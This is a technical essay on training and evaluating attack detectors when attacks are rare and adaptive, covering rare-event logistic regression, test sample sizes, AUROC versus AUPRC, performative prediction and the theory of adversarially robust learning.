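The effects of a small training set and a wrong prior are easy to confuse. Liu trained models on a data set of 2,417 cases, 34 of them positive. Discarding negatives until the classes were equal in size left about 50 training cases, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set, because another sample of the same size did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't rule out the wrong prior as the cause. A model that gave every case a probability of 0.5 would have a gap of 0.486 on these data, however many examples it was trained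 on.

Statisticians have worked out the effect of scarcity more exactly for logistic regression. The uncertainty in its estimated weights is

$$V = \left[\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}\right]^{-1}$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of case $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability of being an attack. A larger sum means less uncertainty. A case with a probability of 0.001 enters the sum with a factor of about 0.001, and one with a probability of 0.1 enters with 0.09, or 90 times as much. King and Zeng point out that the actual events usually have the higher probabilities if the model has any explanatory power. One more attack therefore tells the model more than one more benign case.

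Suppose logins from a new country make up 40% of attacks and 10% of benign cases. An engineer wants to know how strongly such a login indicates an attack. Logistic regression measures this as a log odds ratio. The standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{1/a+1/b+1/c+1/d}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of attacks with and without the feature, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for benign cases.

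| Attacks | Benign cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.18 |

A thousand times more benign data reduces the error by 6%. Four times as many attacks reduces it by 42%.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version for ever larger data sets in which the share of events shrinks towards zero while their number keeps growing. The error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_1}$, where $n_1$ is the number of events, not the size of the whole data set. Wang showed that an analyst can discard most of the non-events without losing accuracy in the limit, as long as the rest still greatly outnumber the events. Keeping only about as many non-events as events loses some accuracy. Copying the events to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates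 worse.

King and Zeng therefore advise collecting every available event, and rarely more than two to five times as many non-events. Their example has 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. They say that nearly 300,000 of the peaceful observations could be dropped with only a minor effect on the conclusions. So a security team's money for labelling or more detailed features is usually better spent on attacks than on more benign traffic.

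However, the two groups must come from the same population. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients at a hospital with a random sample of healthy people. The model may learn to identify who goes to the hospital instead of who has cancer. Training on malware feeds carries the same risk.

Small numbers of events also bias the estimates. King and Zeng show that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. In the simplest case they analyse, the estimated log odds are too low by roughly $1/(2n_1)$ when events are rare, where $n_1$ is the number of events in the data. This lowers a small estimated probability by about 2.5% with 20 attacks and about 10% with five. The bias can be larger in models with many features, and King and Zeng provide a correction.

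These results assume that cases are independent, but attacks are often related. A model may learn little more from a thousand sessions of one campaign than from a few dozen, because one group wrote all the prompts or used the same tools. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of campaigns. The theory also assumes that the sample includes every kind of attack. If one kind is missing from the training data, better estimates for the others may not help to catch it.

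### How many cases a test needs

Scarcity limits testing as well. If a detector misses a share $m$ of attacks, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent test attacks is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence:

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A detector that catches all 30 attacks in a test could still miss 9.5% of attacks in use. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 1%, it would have to catch all of 299 attacks. The detector in the earlier table caught 90 of 100 attacks, which is compatible with a true recall from about 83% to 94%.

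The same formula applies to false alerts, where the target is much stricter. To support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, an engineer needs about 300,000 benign records without a single false alert. If one occurs, the number rises to about 474,000. If a detector with 90% recall raises no false alerts on only 30,000 benign records, its false-positive rate could still be 1 in 10,000, and its precision at Axelsson's site could be as low as 15%.

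Benign data are therefore essential for setting a strict threshold, even when they add almost nothing to training. With 100,000 benign cases, a threshold that flags 1 in 100,000 depends on the single highest score among them. The cases must also be varied. Three quiet days at Axelsson's site would supply 300,000 events, but they wouldn't include the benign activity that occurs when the company installs new software.

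False-positive rates are still easier to measure than recall. Nearly all traffic is benign, so an operator can estimate the rate by investigating only the alerts. To estimate recall, the operator must also find the attacks that raised no alert. At Axelsson's prevalence, a random sample would need 1.5 million records to contain 30 attack records, and someone would have to classify every record in the sample correctly. Testers therefore usually use attacks they staged or already knew about, which measures recall only for those attacks.

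Summary measures such as AUROC are also unreliable when a test contains few attacks. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, gave cases random scores 100 times at each of a range of imbalances. The average AUROC stayed at 0.5, but under extreme imbalance the runs above 0.5 averaged about 0.75. A test with a single anomaly would be expected to give this result, because a random score is equally likely to put the anomaly anywhere in the ranking. With 30 attacks and plenty of benign cases, the AUROC of random scores would typically vary by only about 0.05. Adding benign cases without adding attacks won't help much.

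### The dispute over AUPRC

Many researchers respond to rarity by reporting AUPRC instead of AUROC. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made an influential case for this. An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and since neither depends on prevalence, a reader may not notice how many of the alerts are false. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still cites their work as a reason to prefer AUPRC, and in one of its test sets, 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent.

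Two hypothetical detectors at Axelsson's site rank the same 20 attack records differently. Detector A ranks all 20 just below the most suspicious 0.1% of benign records. Detector B ranks 14 above every benign record and places the other six at random among the benign records.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Attacks among the top 20 records | 0 | 14 |
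| Attacks among the top 1,020 records | 20 | 14 |

A team that can investigate 20 records a day should choose B, and choosing by AUROC would be a serious mistake. A team that can investigate 1,020 should choose A if missing attacks would do serious harm. Prevalence is the same for both teams, so rarity by itself doesn't settle which measure is better. This is the main argument of McDermott and colleagues. They also found that of the 257 papers that cited a source for the opposite claim, 135 cited only sources that don't make it.

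Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reject the related complaint that AUROC exaggerates performance when positives are rare. In their simulations of three classifiers, as in the earlier five-case example, AUPRC changed with the share of positives while median AUROC stayed the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions (2024)* agrees that AUPRC is usually lower than AUROC because it measures something else. It adds that researchers should not conflate the rarity of positives with the seriousness of errors.

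For teams that care only about the highest-scoring cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest using the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. This measure doesn't depend on prevalence, but the choice of limit can change which detector ranks higher. At their limit of 10%, detector A still beats B, with an average recall of 99% against about 72%. At a limit of 1 in 10,000, A detects no attacks and B ranks higher. Attack detection at Axelsson's scale needs a limit about that low, and enough benign cases to measure it.

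Another drawback of AUPRC for security is that it depends on prevalence, which is seldom the same in test sets as in real traffic. Random scores get an AUPRC about equal to the share of positives, so an AUPRC of 0.90 can be worthless on a common image benchmark where 90% of the test cases count as anomalies, as Hermary and colleagues note. On the card payments, random scores would get about 0.0017. According to Richardson and colleagues, subtracting this baseline or dividing by it does not make results from different data sets comparable, because the effect of prevalence depends on the classifier. Recall and the false-positive rate at a chosen threshold are easier to apply to real traffic. An operator can combine them with an estimate of local prevalence, using Bayes' rule, to estimate precision, provided the attacks and benign cases resemble those in the test.

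Choosing a model by AUPRC can also favor groups where positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly picked whichever small random change to the ranking most improved the overall AUPRC. This improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group. The effect was weaker on real data, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A bank that chose its fraud detector this way could protect customers in high-fraud regions better than those elsewhere.

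## Why the lowest expected error can be the wrong target

The calculations so far assume that future attacks will resemble past ones whichever detector a team installs, which is false when attackers adapt.

### Expected risk and deployed risk

Standard training looks for a detector $f$ with a low expected risk, its average loss on a fixed distribution $P$. Call this $R_P(f)$.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model instead. Write $D(f)$ for the distribution of cases that arrive once people have responded to detector $f$. The detector's deployed risk is its average loss on those cases:

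$$R_{D(f)}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D(f)}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this performative risk, and use the term for any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Attackers have the opposite effect by responding to a detector in ways that make its predictions wrong.

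An engineer can compare the expected risks of many detectors on one set of past cases, but not their deployed risks, because each detector affects which cases arise and the engineer has only seen those that arose under the detector in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that current data generally don't show how any other model would perform after deployment. Attack detection is a little easier because ordinary customers mostly don't know or care which detector is running. Past data therefore still give a fair estimate of the false-positive rate, but they can't predict recall.

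Standard training does come with a guarantee, but the guarantee is about $P$. Suppose an engineer counts the mistakes that each rule in a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ makes on $n$ independent cases from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule's error on the sample is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its error on $P$. For 16 rules and a million cases, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.18 percentage points. With 100 million cases it is 0.018. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), theory of this kind covers only the distribution that the sample came from and leaves out extrapolation to different conditions.

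Deployed risk is the sum of three terms:

$$R_{D(f)}(f) = \underbrace{R_{\text{emp}}(f)}_{\text{error on the sample}} + \underbrace{\big[R_P(f)-R_{\text{emp}}(f)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{\big[R_{D(f)}(f)-R_P(f)\big]}_{\text{attackers' response}}$$

More data from $P$ shrinks the sampling error. It does nothing to the response term, which doesn't contain $n$.

### Drift that ignores the detector

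*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes endogenous shifts, which a model's deployment causes, from exogenous shifts, which have other causes, such as an ageing population in a medical data set. In security, a shift is exogenous when the software that victims use changes, and endogenous when malware authors rebuild their malware to evade a detector.

Exogenous and endogenous changes call for different remedies. If the change is exogenous, every candidate detector will face the same new cases, so a team can collect recent data, compare the candidates and install the best. If the change is endogenous, recent data show how attackers responded to the old detector, and they will respond to the replacement in turn. Both kinds of change usually happen together. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent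 and only partly adversarial, affecting background traffic as well as attacks.

Ordinary drift monitoring can't distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions from drift with other causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment that can. It divides the range of a feature into blocks, gives every case in a block the same prediction regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If the number of cases in a block rises or falls depending on the prediction it receives, the predictions are causing the change. In the paper's simulations, the test worked better the longer each pattern of predictions stayed in force, but it gave a false alarm in up to 20% of runs where predictions had no effect. The main experiments used feedback that attracts more cases, which is the opposite of evasion,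 and the paper covers evasive feedback only in an appendix. The test also has a serious drawback for a security team, because arbitrary predictions on live traffic let some attacks through and block innocent users.

Some responses by attackers are hard to detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers fraudsters who change their methods while keeping the overall statistics of transactions the same. Monitoring the transactions alone will not reveal the problem, and the labels that would reveal it arrive late.

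### A constructed example with two signs

Suppose 1% of messages are attacks, and a filter checks each message for two signs of an attack. Sign A, such as a particular turn of phrase, is easy for attackers to remove. It appears in 95% of attacks and 0.1% of benign messages. Sign B is hard to remove without making the attack less effective. It appears in 80% of attacks and 0.5% of benign messages. All the numbers are invented, and the two signs occur independently among attacks and among benign messages. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a realistic example of a sign like B, the link to malware in a spam message. A spammer who removes the link defeats the purpose of sending the message.

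A message can show both signs, one of them or neither, which gives four combinations and 16 possible rules. The rule with the fewest mistakes on past data raises an alert for every combination that is more likely than not to be an attack.

| Signs present | Share of attacks | Share of benign messages | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 76% | 0.0005% | 99.9% |
| A only | 19% | 0.0995% | 66% |
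| B only | 4% | 0.4995% | 7.5% |
| Neither | 1% | 99.4005% | 0.01% |

Of the 16 rules, the one with the lowest expected error is therefore to alert on A, whether or not B is present. It misses 5% of attacks, which are 0.050% of all messages, and raises false alerts on another 0.099%, for a total error of 0.149%. Alerting on B instead misses attacks that make up 0.200% of all messages and raises false alerts on 0.495%, for a total of 0.695%. Minimising expected risk therefore leads to A, with any amount of past data.

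Then the attackers stop using A wherever it gives them away.

| Rule | Error on past data | Error after the response | Recall after the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on A | 0.149% | 1.099% | 0% |
| Alert on B | 0.695% | 0.695% | 80% |
| Alert on "A and B" | 0.240% | 1.000% | 0% |
| Alert on "A or B" | 0.604% | 0.794% | 80% |
| Never alert | 1.000% | 1.000% | 0% |

Alerting on A is now worse than having no detector, because it misses every attack and still raises false alerts. The response term for this rule is 1.099 − 0.149 = 0.950 percentage points, which is the share of messages that were attacks it used to catch. Requiring both signs fails in the same way. Accepting either sign still catches 80% of the attacks through B, but A now adds only false alerts. If attackers can add or remove A at will, B has the lowest deployed risk of all 16 rules, even though its expected risk is more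 than four times that of A.

More old data can also hide the failure. Suppose the team combines its existing 12 months of data with a month collected after the response, and every label is correct. On the pooled data, alerting on A has an error of 0.222% and is still the best rule, although its error in use is 1.099%. That rule remains the best until the new data make up about 48% of the pool.

Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) report a similar result for spam in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They tested a standard filter on a public collection of emails, then added to each spam message one word that is common in legitimate mail. The share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50% on average, though the second figure varied widely between runs. The false-positive rate didn't change, because they hadn't altered the legitimate mail. They describe a similar problem in fraud,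 where someone who learns that one huge payment looks suspicious can make several smaller ones.

Predictive accuracy does not distinguish A from B. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model uses a car's colour and its number of safety features, both correlated with claims. A customer can get a lower premium by choosing another colour, with no effect on the risk of an accident. Adding safety features also lowers the premium, but it makes a claim less likely too. Past claims alone don't reveal this difference. To prefer B, an engineer has to know something about how attacks work and what it would take to change them.

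### How rarity makes adaptation worse

When attacks are rare, a detector can lose all its recall while its average error barely rises. If only the attackers change, the response term can't exceed prevalence times recall. The collapse of rule A adds 0.095 percentage points to its error at a prevalence of 0.1%, and less than 0.01 points at a prevalence of 0.01%.

The number of alerts also becomes a weaker warning as attacks become rarer. At 1% prevalence, rule A raises 10,490 alerts per million messages before attackers respond and 990 afterward, a drop analysts would notice. At 0.01%, the number falls from 1,095 to 1,000, which analysts could mistake for normal variation. Analysts who investigate every alert would see that the alerts no longer included real attacks, but they might conclude that the attackers had given up.

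Rarity also weakens the fallback. At 0.1% prevalence, alerting on B errs in 0.52% of cases, about five times as often as never alerting. B is worth using only if a miss costs enough more than a false alert. If a miss costs $c$ times as much, B beats never alerting when

$$c > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}} = 999\times\frac{0.005}{0.8} \approx 6.2$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence the figure is about 0.6, so B is worthwhile even if a miss is slightly less harmful than a false alert. At 0.01% it is about 62.

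Retraining can then make things worse if it counts false alarms and missed attacks equally. At 0.1% prevalence, the best rule on past data is "A and B", with an error of 0.024%. Once attackers drop A, a message with only B has about a 14% chance of being an attack, so a detector retrained on the new data will never raise an alert. Weighting missed attacks by the harm they cause prevents this, but it does not protect against the next change in attackers' behaviour.

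### Why class weights don't solve the problem

Engineers often give attacks more weight in training because attacks are rare or because missing one is harmful. This weighting makes attacks appear more common, but it doesn't account for attackers changing what their attacks look like.

Giving each attack a weight of 10 has the same effect on the average loss as including ten copies of it. *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, follows Elkan in treating a weight as a multiplier on the proportion of attacks.

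Reweighting the classes is the right correction when only their proportions change, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls prior shift. If the proportions stay the same but the members of a class look different, it calls the change conditional shift. For prior shift, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) shows how to estimate the risk under the new proportions by weighting each class by its new share divided by its old share. Like the earlier correction for balanced training data, these weights assume that each class still looks the same, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) writes as an unchanged $p(x \mid y)$. In the two-sign example, attacks are 1% of messages both before and after the attackers respond, so each class gets a weight of exactly 1 and the correction doesn't change the detector.

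A larger weight would change the detector, but it can't make B the best rule on past data. At 1% prevalence, the best rule is to alert on "A and B" at weights from about 0.0007 to 0.52, on A from 0.52 to 12.4, on "A or B" from 12.4 to about 9,840, and on every message at higher weights. B is never the best rule because a weight multiplies the odds of an attack by the same factor for every combination of signs. A message with only A remains more suspicious than a message with only B, so any weight high enough to flag the second also flags the first. If the engineer can use only one sign, A is the better choice at every weight because it has fewer misses and fewer false alerts.

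Heavy weights help a little here. A team that used a weight of 20 would get a detector that raises an alert on A or B, and it would still catch 80% of attacks after attackers responded. But this depends on B being the only other sign available. If there were a second sign as good as A and also easy for attackers to drop, the weight needed for B to raise an alert on its own would rise from 12.4 to 247. At a weight of 20, the detector would rely on the two easily dropped signs and catch nothing once attackers had dropped both.

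Class weights in training may not be the best way to account for some errors being worse than others. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a miss counted 99 times as much as a false positive. They trained some networks with that weight and others without it, then adjusted the unweighted networks' predictions afterwards. The unweighted networks had the lower weighted loss in every run and at every stage of training. A test on ordinary photographs also favoured adjusting afterwards. Autor and colleagues explain that the weight pushes all predictions towards "pneumonia", so telling uncertain cases apart reduces the training loss less. They used fixed data sets, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

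The engineer could, in principle, weight individual cases to reflect what attackers will do. In the example, 5% of past attacks lack A. If the engineer gives these attacks 20 times the usual weight and discards the other attacks, the training data will look like the data after attackers drop A, and the detector will learn to rely on B. But the engineer has to know in advance which sign the attackers will drop. The detector would also have few attacks to learn from, about ten in a collection of 200. If every past attack had A, no set of weights could produce an example without it.

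### When the standard method is good enough

If $D(f)$ is the same for every detector, the one with the lowest expected risk also has the lowest deployed risk, as Perdomo and colleagues note. In practice, some attackers respond and others don't. If a share $s$ of attackers drop A, the error of rule A is

$$0.149\% + s \times 0.950\%$$

which stays below the 0.695% error of rule B until $s$ reaches 57%. So expected-risk minimisation can pick the right detector even when many attackers adapt. The margin is smaller if misses are costly. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alert, A stops being the better choice when 20% of attackers drop it, and if a miss costs 100 times as much, when 16% do.

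Attackers may fail to adapt because they can't see what gave them away. A filter that blocks messages immediately is easy to probe, since an attacker can discover the rule by sending two test messages, one with A and one without. A service that records its alerts silently and bans accounts weeks later reveals much less. Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because information about a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn the classifier from its decisions. Malware authors may not need to test their programs on a victim. *Trident* (2026) cites earlier research which found that they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no scanner detects them.

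Attackers may also lack the resources to remove B. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, people alter their input only if they gain more from a better decision than they spend on the alteration. An attacker will therefore remove B if the attack is worth more than the resources needed to remove it. B isn't safe against everyone, because removing it may be worthwhile for a spy who wants one particular target even when it isn't for a spammer.

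Even a cheap change may not be profitable if few victims use the detector. Suppose an attacker sends the same malware to 1,000 companies, expects to make $10 from each, and would have to spend $500 to rewrite it. A rewrite would gain the attacker only $100 if ten of the companies have a detector that catches the original, but $2,000 if 200 do. By this reasoning, a small company's home-made rule could outlast a better one used in a popular security product, at least against attackers who don't care which companies they hit.

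Finally, a team may retrain faster than attackers adapt. Suppose attackers need 30 days to drop whichever easily avoided sign a detector uses, and the team can always find another sign as good as A. A series of such detectors will have a lower average error than B if the team replaces each one within about 40 days of its failure. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alert, the team has less than six days to replace each one. That may be too short even to collect labels, since some card frauds take up to ten days to be discovered.

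The assumption that another good sign is always available may be wrong. In the two-sign example, once attackers have dropped A, the team switches to B when it retrains on the latest data. Attackers then have no reason to avoid A, so they start using it again, and the team goes back to A the next time it retrains. More precisely, the rule with the lowest error on the latest data alerts on B only when A is absent, because every remaining message with A is benign. Attackers who put A back would get past that rule too.

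Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the general problem that a retrained model soon needs retraining again, and a model that is no longer the best stays in use until then. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) adds that each update is likely to cause new drift. Repeated retraining converges under some mathematical conditions, but Perdomo and colleagues also give a simple case in which it alternates between two models forever.

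## What robust training can guarantee and what it costs

Robust training accounts for the versions of each attack that attackers could have sent, while standard training uses only the attacks they did send. For each attack, engineers specify a manipulation set, which contains every version an attacker could produce that still serves the attack's purpose. For a spam message, this might be every rewording that keeps the link. The aim is to find the detector that performs best when each attack arrives in the version that is hardest for that detector to catch.

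### Robust risk

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define the robust risk of a detector $f$ as its average loss when an adversary replaces each case $x$ with the worst member of its manipulation set $U(x)$:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} \ell(f(z),y)\Big]$$

Robust training is a min-max problem in which the engineer minimises the detector's loss and the adversary maximises it. The inner step holds the detector fixed and searches each example's manipulation set for the version with the highest loss, which for an attack is the version with the lowest score. The outer step adjusts the detector to reduce its loss on those versions. Adversarial training repeats the two steps, so the attacks used for training change as the detector changes.

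The inner step is easy for some detectors. If the score is a weighted sum of features and an attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, the worst version lowers the score by exactly $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a neural network, engineers usually have to use an approximate search that moves the features step by step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the search misses the worst version, the training loss understates the robust risk.

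The definition above lets the adversary alter cases of both classes. In attack detection, that would mean customers rewriting harmless messages to make them look malicious. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, assume instead that attackers choose what to send while benign cases keep a fixed distribution. Robust risk then has a worst-case term for attacks and an ordinary term for benign cases:

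$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} \ell(f(z),1)\Big] + (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\ell(f(x),0)\big]$$

In the two-sign example, alerting on B has the lowest robust risk.

Robust risk is useful because deployed risk can't exceed it, whichever versions of their attacks the attackers choose. This holds if prevalence and benign traffic stay the same and every new attack is in the manipulation set of some attack drawn from the old distribution. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, prove the general form, that a detector's risk against a strong adversary is at least its risk against any weaker one.

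The worst-case term is the harder one to estimate, and it depends entirely on the smaller class, the attacks. The earlier formula for sampling error also applies to worst-case mistakes, provided the inner step is exact. Suppose a team has a million cases, 200 of them attacks, and is choosing among 16 rules. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.18 percentage points for the false-positive rate but 12.7 points for the share of attacks that could evade the detector. Adversarial training may generate thousands of altered versions of the 200 attacks, but the sample size in the formula is still 200. The altered versions show how known attacks could change but add no information about attacks missing from the sample.

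### Which robust detectors can be learned

With 16 rules to choose from, estimating robust error takes no more data than estimating ordinary error. But most detectors come from infinite classes of rules. The theory measures the richness of such a class by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can divide into alerts and non-alerts in every possible way. The dimension is 1 for rules that set a threshold on a single score, because no threshold flags the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher. It is $d+1$ for linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of $d$ features with a threshold.

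In the standard theory, a class of rules with a finite VC dimension is learnable. Given enough examples, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them will probably be almost as good as the best rule in the class, whatever distribution the examples come from.

Cullina and colleagues extended this theory by treating the adversary as part of the rule. They replace each rule with a "corrupted" one, which gives the usual answer for a case if the original rule gives the same answer throughout the manipulation set. Otherwise it gives a special answer that always counts as wrong. Learning the original rules against an adversary is equivalent to learning the corrupted rules without one. If $D$ is the VC dimension of the corrupted class, a sample of

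$$n = C\,\frac{D\log(D/\epsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

cases is enough to get within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable robust risk with probability $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant.

Cullina and colleagues proved that $D$ is still $d+1$ for linear rules when the overall size of the attacker's changes is limited. A linear detector with 100 features therefore has a dimension of 101 with or without the adversary. If attackers can change $k$ of the features without limit, the dimension falls to $d+1-k$, because any rule that gives weight to those features is always wrong. The theorem also holds for a sample of attacks alone, so it covers the worst-case term in the split version, with the number of attacks as the sample size.

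For linear detectors, the bound concerns only how close a learner gets to the best robust rule, which may still be much less accurate than the best ordinary one. For other classes, Cullina and colleagues showed that the adversary can make the dimension arbitrarily larger or smaller.

Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of rules with a VC dimension of at most 1 in which minimising robust error on the sample can fail however large the sample is. The construction starts with a set of attacks whose manipulation sets don't overlap. Every rule flags all the original attacks but misses some altered versions of them. Each rule misses altered versions of a different subset of the attacks, and no two rules miss the same altered version.

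A learner can easily find a rule with no blind spots near the attacks in its sample. But the sample doesn't show which other attacks will occur, so the learner can't ensure that the rule's blind spots are away from them. For any sample size, there is a class of this kind that contains a perfectly robust rule, yet a learner that must choose from the class has at least a 1 in 7 chance of a robust risk above 1/8. Combining these classes gives a single class that such a learner can't robustly learn with any amount of data. The problem remains even if benign cases are never altered, because all the cases in the sample can be attacks.

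The remedy is to let the learner output a rule from outside the class. Montasser and colleagues trained many rules on small parts of the sample and combined them by majority vote. Because the rules make different mistakes, the vote can be right about every version of an attack even though each rule is wrong about some. They proved that this works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every manipulation set.

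Guaranteeing robustness may require a lot of data. In general, the upper bound on the sample size needed grows exponentially with the VC dimension, though for linear rules it grows only with roughly the square of that dimension. Because these are upper bounds, less data may be enough. If each attack has at most $k$ versions, another upper bound grows only slightly faster than $\log k$, so going from a thousand versions to a million roughly doubles it.

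The failing class rules out a general proof that low robust error on the sample leads to low robust error in use, although the class is artificial and nobody would build a detector from it. Montasser (2023) concludes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that robust learning has to go beyond empirical risk minimisation.

### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how much more data robust training needs for one simple distribution. Each case has $d$ features. Cases in one class average $\theta$ and cases in the other average $-\theta$, where the entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size. Each feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$. Each feature is therefore only weak evidence of the class, but together they are strong evidence,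 so one labelled example is enough to train a linear rule with an error of at most 1%.

Robustness takes more examples because an adversary can exploit errors in the weights that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose the learner uses the average of $n$ examples as its weights. The noise in each weight is then about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. In an ordinary case, the noise in different weights mostly cancels, and the useful part of the score adds up to about $d$. But an adversary who can shift every feature by $\epsilon$ chooses the direction of each shift to match the weight, so nothing cancels. The score moves by about $\epsilon\, d \cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. For this to stay below $d$, the learner needs

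$$n > \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, up to a constant. Going from 100 features to 10,000 therefore raises the requirement tenfold. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, the robust error of any method is close to 50%, which a rule that always gives the same answer would also achieve.

This is consistent with Cullina and colleagues' result that linear rules need no additional data. Their bound must hold for every distribution, including hard ones where even ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to $d$. The distribution here is easy for ordinary learning, and the adversary removes much of that advantage.

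The number of extra examples that robust training needs also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution, in which every feature is either 1 or −1. Linear rules again need many more examples to be robust, but a rule that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any small shift. Many security features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a file requests a certain permission, and rounding won't help if attackers can change a yes to a no.

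Adversarial training on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, produced a network that fitted its training images even after an adversary had altered them. It correctly classified about 87% of new images when they were unaltered, but only 47% when they were altered. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the data set may be too small for robust training, though the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

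A security team may be worse off than the theory implies. The two classes in the first distribution are mirror images, so the learner gets as much information from a benign example as from an attack. In practice, a million benign messages may provide very little information about how attacks vary.

### Retraining until nothing changes

Robust training relies on the engineer's guess about what attackers can do. Another option is to deploy a detector, see how attackers respond, and retrain on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for this process. A detector is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that arise under its own deployment, so retraining gives the same detector again:

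$$f_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_f\; R_{D(f_{\text{stable}})}(f)$$

A detector is performatively optimal if it has the lowest deployed risk of all detectors:

$$f_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_f\; R_{D(f)}(f)$$

Neither property implies the other. In the two-sign example, alerting on B is optimal but not stable, because retraining switches back to A.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. There are two kinds of coin, $X=1$ and $X=-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. Suppose that predicting an outcome makes it less likely, as it does with attackers, so that the true probability of heads is $\tfrac12+(0.3-0.5\,\theta)X$. Three choices of $\theta$ stand out when the loss is squared error.

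| Model | $\theta$ | Deployed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit before any model is deployed | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.20 | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 0.15 | 0.205 |

The standard model does no better than predicting 50% for every coin. With repeated retraining, $\theta$ goes from 0.30 to 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.1875, and eventually settles at 0.20. It reaches the optimal value, 0.15, in the second round but then moves away, because 0.225 better fits the data that the optimal model produces.

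For general models, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\epsilon$ is the most that the data distribution can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. The shift is measured by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other. $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which ensures that there is a single best model for any data, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, retraining converges to a stable model if people respond only slightly to small changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

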